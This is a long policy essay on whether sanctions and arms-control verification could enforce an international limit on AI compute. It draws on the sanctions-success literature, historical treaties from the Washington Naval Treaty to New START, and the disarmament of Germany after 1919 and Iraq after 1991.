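Hufbauer and colleagues examined 174 cases, from the blockade of Germany in the First World War to a threat against Ecuador in 2000. They split some cases by target, goal or period, which gave them 204 observations. They scored each observation from 1 to 4 for how far the sender achieved its goal, and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed. They then multiplied the two scores and counted a result of 9 or more as a success. Sanctions therefore count as a failure when the sender achieved its goal completely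 (4) with only minor help from them (2), but as a success when it achieved part of its goal (3) with substantial help from them (3).

By this standard, sanctions succeeded 34% of the time.

| Sender's goal | Successes | Attempts | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modest change of policy | 22 | 43 | 51% |
| Change of regime, or democratisation | 25 | 80 | 31% |
| Stopping a minor military adventure | 4 | 19 | 21% |
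| Weakening the target's military potential | 9 | 29 | 31% |
| Other major change of policy | 10 | 33 | 30% |

Hufbauer's *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed* extends the count to 2014 and 224 episodes, and the overall success rate is still about a third. The United States has become much less successful when it acts alone, succeeding in 10 of 19 attempts before 1970 and 11 of 54 afterwards.

The difference in success rates between modest goals and the rest is some of the best statistical evidence for narrow demands. Sechser sorts demands by subject, whereas Hufbauer and colleagues call a goal modest if it is small relative to the target's national values. Releasing a political prisoner is one example. They may classify a goal as major even though the sender thinks it small, if the target takes it more seriously. Their classification is therefore close to a test of whether the demand is narrow.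 Their regression analysis, which controls for other differences between cases, also supports the claim that the difficulty of the goal matters.

But hindsight may have affected these judgements too, and the evidence is not encouraging for anyone planning a compute limit. Hufbauer and colleagues classed attempts to stop states acquiring nuclear weapons as attempts to weaken military potential, and a limit on computation would probably belong in that category too if the target wanted AI for its armed forces.

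Pape thinks nearly all the successes were wrongly counted. He reexamined the study's second edition, published in 1990, which claimed 40 successes in 115 cases. He argues that direct or indirect force decided the outcome in 18 of the 40. In eight, he found no evidence that the target had made the concession. Six were not economic sanctions as he defines them, which excludes disputes over the terms of trade, and three were indeterminate. That leaves five successes, or about 4% of the 115 cases.

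Kimberly Ann Elliott, who co-wrote the study, replied that Pape had mistaken its purpose. She and her colleagues had asked whether sanctions contributed to the result the sender wanted, but he had read them as claiming that sanctions caused that result. Pape (1998) defended his original findings in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. Baldwin, another political scientist, noticed that governments were using sanctions more and more while scholars kept denying their usefulness, and suggested that the two groups were talking about different things.

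Which count to use depends on what the coalition would do if sanctions failed. The 34% is more useful to a coalition that is prepared to fight and wants to know whether sanctions would help, while one that has ruled out force should give more weight to Pape's 4%. That figure may underestimate what sanctions can do alone, because some senders went to war before sanctions had much time to work. In December 1990 Hufbauer and Schott told Congress that sanctions would probably force Iraq out of Kuwait within one or two years. The war began the following month, before their prediction could be tested.

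Senders have also tried narrowing the sanction instead of the demand, by targeting luxury goods or a single industry. According to CNAS's *Five Key Conditions Associated with Successful Sanctions Outcomes* (2019), conventional trade and financial sanctions produce some meaningful change about 40% of the time, while most of these targeted measures do so only about 20% of the time. Hufbauer and colleagues likewise found that successful sanctions did more damage than failed ones, costing the target 3.3% of its national product on average, compared with 1.6%. These averages exclude the United Nations sanctions on Iraq, which were severe enough to distort them.

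### Why rivals concede less

*The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner 1999) begins by contrasting severe sanctions that failed with milder ones that succeeded. The sanctions on Iraq from 1990 had almost universal support and cost the country about half its pre-war national product, yet Iraq would not leave Kuwait. In 1991 the United States, acting alone, withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees to make Israel stop building new settlements in the occupied territories. Israel's prime minister, Yitzhak Shamir, refused and then lost the election of June 1992. His successor, Yitzhak Rabin, agreed to freeze new settlements in return for the guarantees.

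Drezner attributes the difference to fear of future disputes, which Sechser, and separately Cebul and colleagues, studied in military crises. A rival expects many more disputes with the sender, whereas an ally expects few and can judge the demand by what it would immediately gain or lose by conceding.

A sender is more willing to impose sanctions when it expects future conflict with the target. It sanctions a friend only when the friend would suffer much more than the sender. It is eager to sanction a rival even when both sides would suffer about equally, because it wants to deny the rival any advantage. Senders therefore use sanctions most readily against the states that will concede least.

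*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* found that sanctions succeeded in 46% of cases when sender and target had previously been on cordial terms, 33% when relations were neutral, and 19% when they were antagonistic. Only nine of the nearly 50 attempts in the antagonistic group succeeded, and seven of those nine involved military force or the threat of it. Friendly countries also trade more with each other, but Hufbauer and colleagues found that the warmth of relations predicted success better than the amount of trade did.

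Even modest demands rarely worked on antagonistic targets. The published percentages imply one success in eight attempts, compared with 21 in 35 against friendly and neutral targets. Eight attempts are too few for a precise rate, but they suggest that reducing a demand does not make up for a hostile relationship. A rival may think about what it will have to give up next, as Japan seems to have done during the 1941 oil embargo.

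### Threats that make sanctions unnecessary

A list of imposed sanctions leaves out targets that gave in to a threat alone. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945–2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi 2014) therefore covers threats as well. In 567 of its 1,412 cases (40%), the sender never imposed sanctions. We can't treat that 40% as a success rate, because it includes threats that the sender dropped. The dataset records whether the target gave in, the two sides settled, the sender backed down or nothing was resolved, and whether this happened before or after sanctions began.

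Their data also cover a wider range of disputes. Nearly half the cases concern only trade, and Pape would exclude them. The United States was the main sender in 48% of cases. It was also the most frequent target, followed by Japan and South Korea, so many of these disputes were between countries that traded heavily with each other. In an earlier version of the data, severe costs to the target and the involvement of an international institution were both associated with success, for threats as well as imposed sanctions.

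Some successful threats are still missing from the data. Senders very often make threats in private, according to EconoFact, a website that explains economic research. A law can also act as a permanent threat to every state. American law, for example, provides for sanctions on any state that explodes a nuclear device or sponsors terrorists. Morgan and colleagues count such a law as a threat only against states that break it, since otherwise every country with no interest in a bomb would count as a success. But this also leaves out any government that wanted a bomb and decided against it because of the law. The newer Global Sanctions Data Base, which covers 1950 to 2022, doesn't capture such decisions either, because no sanction followed.

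Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, studies which states started nuclear weapons programmes, using a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000. Congress made the threat of sanctions credible in the late 1970s, and he argues that this threat has since deterred states that depend heavily on the United States from starting programmes. The states that went ahead were isolated and had little to lose, and sanctions did not stop them. Imposed sanctions have therefore mostly failed, although the sanctions policy has helped to slow the spread of nuclear weapons.

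Suppose, for illustration, that a government values a nuclear programme at 7 and would lose 10 under sanctions. If it is sure that sanctions would follow, it never starts. If it thinks they are only 50% likely, it expects to lose 5 and goes ahead, but it has good reason to stop once the sender convinces it that sanctions are coming. A government with few foreign ties might lose only 4. It starts the programme even though it expects sanctions, so it learns nothing new when the sender imposes them.

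Sanctions can sometimes stop a programme already under way. Miller (2014), in *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, concludes from the histories of Pakistan and Taiwan that a credible threat of sanctions can do this if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated that risk. Hufbauer credits threats alone with turning South Korea and Taiwan away from nuclear weapons in the 1970s.

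In a roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for international security scholars, reviewers of Miller's later book largely accepted his argument. One difficulty is that he counts dependence on American protection as well as on American trade. A state under American protection has more to lose from a quarrel with Washington, but it also has less need for its own nuclear weapons. His case is helped by his finding that dependent states were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons after the sanctions laws of the late 1970s, because many of them already had American protection before then. But other things also changed in those years, and it is hard to say how much of the decline the laws explain.

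If Miller is right, threats of sanctions over a compute limit would work best before a state has begun a forbidden project and against states that rely on the coalition for trade or defence. A powerful rival with its own industry would be much harder to deter.

### Pressing firms instead of governments

Since 2005 the US Treasury has relied heavily on private companies to make its sanctions work. Eric Lorber, in a response to Hufbauer, describes how the Treasury made European and Asian firms choose between access to American financial markets and business with Iran. Many left Iran, even though their own governments objected that the United States was applying its laws abroad.

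*The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine when a powerful state should pressure firms and when it should pressure their government. One example is the Dutch company ASML, which makes machines for producing advanced chips. To keep these machines out of China, the United States could threaten the company or ask the Dutch government to control its exports.

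In the model, a small country has two industries. The first relies entirely on an input from the powerful state. The second uses that input together with a rival's technology, which becomes more profitable as more firms adopt it. The powerful state wants the second industry to give up the rival's technology, and threatens to cut off its own input.

Suppose the input is worth 3 to the second industry, and the rival's technology is worth 5 if all the firms use it but only 2 to a firm using it alone. A firm that expects the others to give up the technology compares 3 with 2 and gives it up too. The firms' government can keep the technology available to the whole industry by refusing the demand, so it compares 3 with 5 and refuses. Pressing the firms one at a time therefore works even though their government would refuse the same demand.

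But the government must also consider the first industry. If the input is worth 4 there, complying preserves 7 (4 + 3) and refusing preserves 5, so the government will order the second industry to comply. Pressing a government therefore lets the powerful state use its hold over one industry to change what another does. Clayton and colleagues conclude that the powerful state should press firms when the technology depends strongly on widespread use, and press the government when it has little hold over the firms whose behaviour it wants to change.

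The paper is theoretical and has not been peer-reviewed. When firms are the targets, the model also assumes that their government won't protect them, though a government of any size could. In the example, a firm that expects the others to keep the rival's technology would keep it too.

Pressing firms seems most useful for denial, since a company can stop selling a machine even if its customer's government objects. It is less useful for verification, because a foreign bank that refuses to lend to a data centre still cannot let inspectors into it. The pressure may also be hard to reverse, because a government can't order wary banks to return after it repeals a sanction. Miller (2019) recommends that senders offer export credits and guarantees after a nuclear deal, and say clearly which business is legal, so that the target receives the relief it was promised.

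### Keeping sanctions up for years

Most of this research examines whether a sanction produced a concession. To enforce a lasting limit, a sanction has to keep working after the concession, or remain a credible threat while the target is complying, and the target's position tends to improve over time.

A country under sanctions can buy through third countries, develop its own products, or find a powerful ally. Germany obtained supplies from neutral neighbours in both world wars, despite an unusually determined effort to stop it. Hufbauer and colleagues doubt that anyone can block a target's trade completely. They found that cases in which another major power helped the target lasted more than 13 years on average, compared with under six years for the rest. The help probably prolonged some of these cases, but long cases also give rivals of the sanctioning country more time to get involved.

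Coalitions also weaken over time. Successful sanctions lasted 4.4 years on average, and failed ones lasted 8.4. Again, this doesn't prove that the delay caused the failure, since senders keep up sanctions that have not yet worked. But the members of a coalition rarely suffer equally. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Western governments struggled to agree on sanctions, mainly because Europe stood to lose much more than the United States. Hufbauer advises senders to impose the heaviest sanctions at once instead of building up slowly. This is difficult against a strong target because heavy sanctions then usually need a coalition, and forming one takes time and often means weakening the measures.

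Governments are reluctant to lift sanctions, because lifting them before the target complies means admitting failure, and by the time it does comply they may have new demands. The Security Council kept its sanctions on Iraq after the war had freed Kuwait, and attached new demands to them. Miller advises senders to put nonproliferation ahead of their other disputes with the target, and sometimes to also lift unrelated sanctions in return for nuclear restraint. Lifting unrelated sanctions goes further than Pauly's remedy of attaching a separate punishment to each demand, and would be harder to get through a legislature.

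A large economy can also retaliate. Past cases provide little evidence about this, because the median sender in the study by Hufbauer and colleagues had an economy nearly 105 times the size of its target's. China is a very different target. It has banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in electronics and weapons, and has restricted exports of rare earths, which they need for powerful magnets. It later suspended the ban as relations improved.

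In November 2026 the United States tightened its restrictions on technology for China. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, and the suspension of the mineral ban was due to expire later that month. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in the article, thought China should hold off on its rare-earth controls because reinstating them would wreck the two countries' trade truce.

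Retaliation increases the harm a sanction does to the sender, which makes the threat to impose it less believable. It would also divide a coalition if China cut off some members and spared others. China's export controls have the same limits as any other country's, because they hurt Chinese exporters and give other countries a reason to open their own mines and refineries. If the United States and China each spent years preparing for the other's sanctions, both would become less dependent on the other, and neither could count on trade to enforce a limit on the other.

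## Arms-control agreements between rivals

The United States and the Soviet Union traded so little that neither could harm the other much with sanctions, and no court or police force could make either keep an agreement. They still agreed to limit some of their most dangerous weapons, and mostly kept to those limits for years.

### How a treaty holds without an enforcer

If a state breaks an arms-control treaty, its rival can respond by building the forbidden weapon too or by leaving the treaty, which most such treaties allow at a few months' notice. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, notes that the American and Soviet governments did not set up an international body to run their nuclear treaties. They relied on reciprocity, which works only if each side can detect a violation early enough to respond. A government that discovers a secret programme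 only when the weapon is ready may not have time to build its own.

Coe and Vaynman's model shows how good detection has to be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping to a treaty leaves a state 10 better off than if the treaty collapsed. The effort of cheating for a year leaves it 1 worse off, but has a 10% chance of producing a weapon that would leave it 50 better off than a collapse. If the attempt fails and nobody notices, the state keeps the treaty's benefits. If its rival catches it, the treaty collapses.

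With no monitoring, cheating is worth 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 10 − 1, or 13, which is more than the 10 from complying. The state will comply only if its rival has at least a one-in-three chance of catching a failed attempt. If a year's cheating had a 20% chance of success instead of 10%, the required chance of detection would rise to seven in eight. If the chance of success stayed at 10% but the weapon were worth 30 instead of 50, one in nine would be enough. The hundred-and-first nuclear weapon changes the balance of power much less than the first, which is why Coe and Vaynman think it takes less monitoring to hold a state to a hundred than to none.

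The model assumes that a government will act on what it detects. NIPP (2026), an American think tank, argues that the United States often doesn't, and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped, because officials want to protect the negotiating process. The INF Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet intermediate-range land-based missiles, gives this claim some support. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile, but it did not withdraw from the treaty until 2019.

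A slow response can also succeed. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 did not allow one. The United States stayed in the treaty and kept raising the matter in negotiations. In 1989 the Soviet Union admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar.

A government may reasonably tolerate a violation if the treaty still restrains its rival enough to outweigh the harm. But a rival that expects to be forgiven has less reason to comply. In the example, if the monitoring state detects half of all failed attempts and acts on half of those, a failed attempt has a one in four chance of being punished, which is too low to prevent cheating.

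### Limits that outsiders could check

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 gave Britain, the United States and Japan battleship fleets in the ratio 5:5:3 by tonnage, with smaller shares for France and Italy. It also capped the size of each ship and its guns. The treaty had no inspections because battleships were enormous and took years to build, usually in the open. The British Admiralty thought there could be no real doubt about the number of ships or the size of their guns. Governments accepted that a rival might cheat by a small tonnage, which they thought would make little difference.

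The same powers discussed limits on armies and air forces but never agreed on any. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly, so these limits would have required inspectors. Britain refused to let inspectors in. The Admiralty said its stocks of war material had in some respects fallen dangerously low, which was tolerable only while other countries didn't know. Ministers also feared that France would discover how little Britain's promise of help against Germany was worth.

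Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the naval treaty, which expired at the end of 1936. It left openly because it would no longer accept a smaller fleet, so better monitoring would not have saved the treaty. Japan's next steps also suggest that the Admiralty had been overconfident. In 1937 Japan began building the battleship *Yamato*, and it kept the true size of the ship's guns secret for most of the Second World War. If Japan had built *Yamato* while the treaty was in force, other governments would probably have known about the ship but not how far it exceeded the treaty's limits.

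By the 1970s, satellites had made some land-based weapons as easy to count as battleships. In the SALT I agreements of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of long-range missile launchers they had on land and in submarines. The ABM Treaty, signed at the same time, allowed each country only two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, which they later reduced to one. Each side checked the other's compliance mainly by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

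The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit launchers rather than missiles because satellites could count silos and submarines but could not reliably count the missiles themselves. The launcher freeze was a five-year stopgap, but both sides kept observing it after it expired. The ABM Treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew to build defences against missiles from smaller states.

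### What inspectors might learn

Where satellites and spies are not enough, a treaty needs inspectors, and Coe and Vaynman think this need is the main reason arms control is rare. In the numerical example, inspections must have at least a one-in-three chance of catching a failed attempt. Suppose inspectors with that much access would also learn enough about the country's defences to make their own government prefer an attack to the treaty. The inspected state would then be foolish to let them in, but inspectors with less access could not deter cheating. No level of inspection would satisfy both sides, so both would keep arming.

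The problem is worse when the forbidden activity takes place near other secrets. A ban on producing material for nuclear bombs is easier to check than a ban on assembling them, because production needs a few large plants, while assembly could happen at any of many military bases.

Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspectors could learn only whether a state was complying, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state would discover cheating at once and could respond as it would have without a treaty. Neither side would risk anything, and both would save money. This result assumes that weapons are useful only in the contest between the two parties. A government that wants a weapon for prestige, or for use against a third country, might refuse even inspections that posed no security risk.

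The dispute over nuclear testing fits the theory only in part. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) reports that Washington asked for seven inspections a year and Khrushchev offered three. They never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground tests, the only kind for which verifying a ban required inspectors.

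Soviet negotiators had long said compulsory inspections would be a cover for espionage, as Coe and Vaynman would expect. But if Khrushchev could tolerate three inspections, it is hard to believe that seven would have exposed his country to attack. Daley says both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and neither came from a technical expert. American opponents of a full ban pointed out that the Soviet Union might muffle a test by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This was physically possible, but nobody knew how practical it was, so opponents could always use it to argue for more inspections.

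Coe and Vaynman reply to such arguments that domestic politics causes trouble only because inspections are dangerous. If inspections were safe, each government could accept whatever level of inspection would satisfy the other side's most suspicious politicians. That may be true in general, but fear of espionage explains Khrushchev's reluctance better than it explains why the two governments could not settle on five inspections.

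The INF Treaty is stronger evidence, because the same two states failed to agree in 1983 and succeeded in 1987. The missiles it banned were small and mobile, and could avoid detection by satellite by moving at night. In the 1980–83 talks, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", and the Soviet Union refused. American officials eventually realised they could not accept their own proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors look for secrets about stealth aircraft, radar and industrial processes.

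When talks resumed in 1985, negotiators worked on narrower inspections. One Soviet factory made both a banned missile and a permitted one that looked similar from outside. The Americans designed a scanner for the factory exit that could tell the two apart without revealing the permitted missile's design. Both sides knew that some violations might still go undetected but considered the risk acceptable. By 1991 they had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. Inspections ended in 2001 because the treaty allowed them for only 13 years.

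The Soviet leadership had also changed. Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, and his colleagues came to suspect that the armed forces opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. A more suspicious leader might have refused the same scanner. The danger of an inspection therefore depends partly on who is judging it, which makes it hard to predict an agreement from the theory.

### When civilian and military uses look alike

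*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) examines which technologies make this problem worst, considering how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. A treaty needs closer inspection if the uses look alike, and inspectors will see much that is unrelated to it if the technology is widely used.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
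| --- | --- | --- |
| Military and civilian versions look different | Long-range missiles in the 1970s: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: states rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspectors |
| They look alike | Nuclear material: states need close inspection but can tolerate it | Drones, cyber weapons and modern spacecraft: agreements almost always fail |

Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989 produced no agreement. They illustrate the worst combination for arms control, in which weapons are hard to distinguish from peaceful technology and that technology is widely used. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. In the late 1970s Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in a ban. The Americans said the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way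 to prove it. By then armed forces and businesses were both using satellites for many purposes, and the Reagan administration later told Congress that inspections could expose far too much.

Vaynman and Volpe test their theory on 24 military technologies, which make 29 cases because some changed category over time. Only five cases are in the worst category. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to belong there too, but their data exclude components such as microprocessors, so the results do not directly cover a limit on chips.

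Vaynman and Volpe explain SALT I differently from Coe and Vaynman. In 1964 the United States proposed a missile freeze with inspections, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Coe and Vaynman say that better satellites later made inspections unnecessary. Vaynman and Volpe say that the rockets had changed. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch pads for missiles and spacecraft, so the Americans wanted to inspect both. By the early 1970s its missiles were in hardened silos, while larger rockets launched spacecraft from well-known sites.

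Both changes happened over the same few years, so the case can't show which mattered more. The Soviet Union was also well behind in long-range missiles in 1964, when a freeze would have kept it there, but it had caught up by 1972. Vaynman and Volpe accept that equality made a deal more attractive, but say it cannot explain why the two sides had quarrelled over inspections. They are right, though a government that expects to lose from a freeze also has good reason to object to inspections.

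Limits on biological and chemical weapons are harder to enforce. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but has no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a very large secret programme. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, inspectors routinely visit sites that members have declared, and a member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a site that another has not declared. In 2023 the United States destroyed the last of members' declared stockpiles. But no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so inspectors have mostly checked what governments chose to report.

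Vaynman and Volpe put modern biotechnology in the worst category for arms control, but put chemical technology in an easier one, with nuclear material, because armed forces had few uses for chemical weapons. Yet they also say that biological weapons, like chemical ones, belonged to specialised units with narrow missions, and that both industries extend throughout the civilian economy. The two technologies, as they describe them, therefore seem too similar for the difference in category to explain why only the chemical weapons treaty has inspections.

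Quantity may matter more, because an army needs tonnes of a chemical agent, whereas a laboratory can grow a large amount of a germ from a tiny sample. The dates also matter, because the Soviet Union still rejected inspections of its military sites in 1972, but Moscow had accepted them in other treaties by 1993. Later negotiations to add inspections to the biological convention failed, and Daley mentions disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls.

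Reciprocity was also weak in the biological case. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, because his government saw little military use for them. The United States therefore gave up almost nothing by signing, and a threat to resume its programme would have put little pressure on the Soviet Union. When the scale of the Soviet programme became clear, the United States did not restart its own.

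### New START and the Shenzhen declaration

New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and up to 18 inspections a year. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The two governments nevertheless extended the treaty for five years in 2021. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation but said it would respect the limit on warheads. The United States then stopped sending Russia some of the data the treaty required.

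That was small-scale reciprocity, in which each government withheld information without abandoning the limits. It slowed the treaty's collapse but did not produce a replacement. New START expired in February 2026, and Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* reports no agreed successor.

On 19 November 2026, Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen, China, and issued a joint "Declaration toward Peace". According to News' *China, Russia, US say nuclear war cannot be won* (2026), they declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks. Gulf News found no deadline, negotiating format or commitment to a treaty. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* adds that China has repeatedly resisted a three-way agreement with the US and Russia, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs.

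Últimas Noticias' *Rusia, China, EEUU, Gran Bretaña y Francia acuerdan evitar una guerra nuclear* prints a January 2022 statement in which these three countries, Britain and France used the same sentence, less than two months before Russia invaded Ukraine. Reagan and Gorbachev first adopted the sentence together in 1985, and Mint credits their statement with helping lead to the INF Treaty. But by 1985 American and Soviet negotiators were already meeting regularly to discuss particular weapons. The Shenzhen declaration does not limit any weapon, so the parties have nothing to check or violate.

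### Do narrow agreements last longer?

If states keep a treaty only while each finds it worthwhile, a treaty that requires little of them should last longer. The record gives this idea limited support.

| Agreement | In force | What it left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1923–1936 | Numbers of cruisers and submarines |
| Test ban | Since 1963 | Underground tests |
| SALT I launcher freeze | 1972–1977 | Warheads on each missile |
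| ABM Treaty | 1972–2002 | Defences against shorter-range missiles |
| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | Missiles on ships and aircraft, and other countries' missiles |
| New START | 2011–2026 | Shorter-range nuclear weapons and some new Russian systems |

The Partial Test Ban Treaty required little, because both sides could go on developing warheads through underground tests, and it is still in force. But the INF Treaty made both parties destroy a whole class of modern weapons, and it lasted 31 years. Comparing how long narrow and ambitious treaties last is also misleading, because governments often settle for a narrow treaty when they are already on bad terms.

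Most of these agreements did shift competition to whatever they left unrestricted. The Washington treaty capped cruisers at 10,000 tons each but did not limit their number, so the navies built many of that size until a 1930 treaty restricted cruiser fleets too. After SALT I, both superpowers fitted missiles with several warheads each, so their arsenals kept growing although the number of launchers did not. They also conducted more than a thousand underground tests after the 1963 test ban, which did not cover them. Critics of New START made a similar objection before it expired. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* reports that some experts wanted only a short extension in 2021, conditional on talks about the Russian weapons that the treaty did not cover.

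Rivals can want the same arms-control treaty for different reasons. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes three reasons for negotiating limits: to reduce weapons, to make war less likely by stabilising the balance, and to gain an advantage. He argues that Nixon's administration pursued all three in the ABM Treaty. A state seeking an advantage will try to limit the weapons its rival builds best and shift competition to fields where it leads. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, adds that the superpowers used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance of world politics.

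Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, is much more pessimistic. He argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the existing order and its rivals want to overturn it. "Impossible" is too strong, because the INF Treaty removed nearly 2,700 missiles during the Cold War. But Japan's departure from the naval treaty fits his argument and shows a limit of the case for better monitoring. Inspectors can discourage a state from cheating in secret, but they can't keep it in a treaty once it would rather leave and compete in the open.

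When rivals start competing in ways a treaty doesn't limit, whether the treaty has failed depends on what its members wanted from it. The test ban did little to slow the development of warheads, but it ended American and Soviet tests in the atmosphere, which had been spreading radioactive fallout around the world. The naval treaty saved its members the expense of a battleship race for more than a decade. But a treaty meant to prevent anyone from acquiring a capability will achieve much less if it leaves open another route to that capability.

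## Limits imposed on weaker states: Germany, Iraq, Libya and Syria

Germany in 1919, Iraq in 1991, Libya in 2003 and Syria in 2013 all accepted limits on their weapons under threat from stronger states. Each complied mainly because it feared punishment or hoped to end punishment it was already suffering.

| | Demand | Inspectors | Threat | Promise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany, 1919 | An army of 100,000, with no tanks, military aircraft, submarines or poison gas | Allied officers, until 1927 | Occupation of more German territory | Allied troops would leave the Rhineland in stages |
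| Iraq, 1991 | No nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and no missiles with a range above 150 km | United Nations and nuclear inspectors | Continued sanctions and renewed war | An end to sanctions |
| Libya, 2003 | No nuclear or chemical weapons, and no missiles able to carry 500 kg more than 300 km | American and British experts, then international inspectors | Continued American sanctions, and possibly war | Normal relations, and no attempt to overthrow the government |
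| Syria, 2013 | No chemical weapons | International inspectors | American air strikes | No air strikes |

### Germany after 1919

The Treaty of Versailles also abolished conscription in Germany, so that the small army could not build up a large reserve by training new men every year. Allied inspectors arrived in early 1920 and oversaw the destruction of tens of thousands of guns and millions of rifles. Germany was weak afterwards. When France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr, its main industrial region, in January 1923, the German army did not try to stop them.

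In 1921 the Allies threatened to occupy the Ruhr unless Germany accepted a schedule of reparations payments and disarmed. France and Belgium later occupied it over unpaid reparations, so Germany could not have ended the occupation by cooperating with arms inspectors. German workers and officials refused to work with the occupiers, and inspections largely stopped until 1924. The occupation also strained France's finances and its relations with Britain, and neither country wanted to repeat it over a violation as small as a hidden store of rifles.

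The inspectors found many violations of that size, but they had no right to look outside Germany. A front company designed submarines in the Netherlands, and from the mid-1920s German pilots trained at a secret base in the Soviet Union.

By then Britain and France wanted better relations with Germany, which had accepted its western borders in 1925. They withdrew the inspectors in January 1927, although some disputes about disarmament remained. The League of Nations inherited a right to investigate but never used it. The last Allied troops left the Rhineland in 1930, five years early. When Hitler announced in March 1935 that he had an air force and was restoring conscription, the Allies had neither inspectors nor soldiers in the country. Three months later Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a fleet 35% the size of Britain's.

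As with Japan and the naval treaty, better inspections would not have helped. It might have helped a little if the Versailles treaty had seemed fairer. The treaty had presented German disarmament as a step towards limits on all nations, but the other powers had not followed. Hitler would probably have rearmed whatever they did, but many people in Britain thought Germany had a legitimate grievance, which made their government less willing to punish him.

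### Iraq from 1991 to 2003

Israel first tried to stop Iraq's nuclear programme by force alone, bombing the Osirak reactor in 1981. Saddam Hussein responded by hiding the programme and giving it more money. According to Pauly, Israeli intelligence heard nothing about Iraq's secret uranium enrichment until 1989. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which was inspecting Iraq's declared nuclear sites throughout this period, missed it too.

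After the war over Kuwait, the Security Council's Resolution 687 of April 1991 made Iraq's disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. The IAEA took charge of the nuclear programme, and a new United Nations commission, UNSCOM, handled the other weapons programmes. By UNSCOM's count, Iraq destroyed 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and about 690 tonnes of chemical agent under the commission's supervision. Existing sanctions were to continue until Iraq complied, and before the war the country had imported 70% of its food, medicine and agricultural chemicals.

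Saddam at first wanted to restart the nuclear work. He soon changed his mind, but officials declared only what they thought the inspectors already knew. In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed most of what it had not declared. At one enrichment laboratory, workers gutted the buildings, removed the topsoil and put up a replica without traces of enriched uranium. Iraq also destroyed many of the records that could have proved the destruction, so although it was now largely disarmed, it could not prove it.

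In August 1995 Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraqi officials did not know what he would reveal, so they packed documents into a henhouse on Kamil's chicken farm and hinted that the inspectors should look there. The CIA concluded in 2004 that this had been a real attempt to disclose the programmes while blaming Kamil for hiding them. In 1995, however, the documents made inspectors trust Iraq less, because they described a bigger biological weapons effort than inspectors had suspected and suggested that Iraq was good at hiding things and confessed only when caught.

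Saddam also had reason to doubt that a full confession would help him. France and Russia wanted to reward partial compliance with partial relief, but the United States and Britain did not. In May 1991 Robert Gates, then President Bush's deputy national security adviser, said that sanctions would stay until Saddam was gone. Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, said in March 1997 that she disagreed with countries that wanted sanctions lifted if Iraq met its weapons obligations. In October 1998 Congress made it official policy to remove Saddam's government. By then Iraq had stopped cooperating. Saddam had told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. In December the inspectors left, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days.

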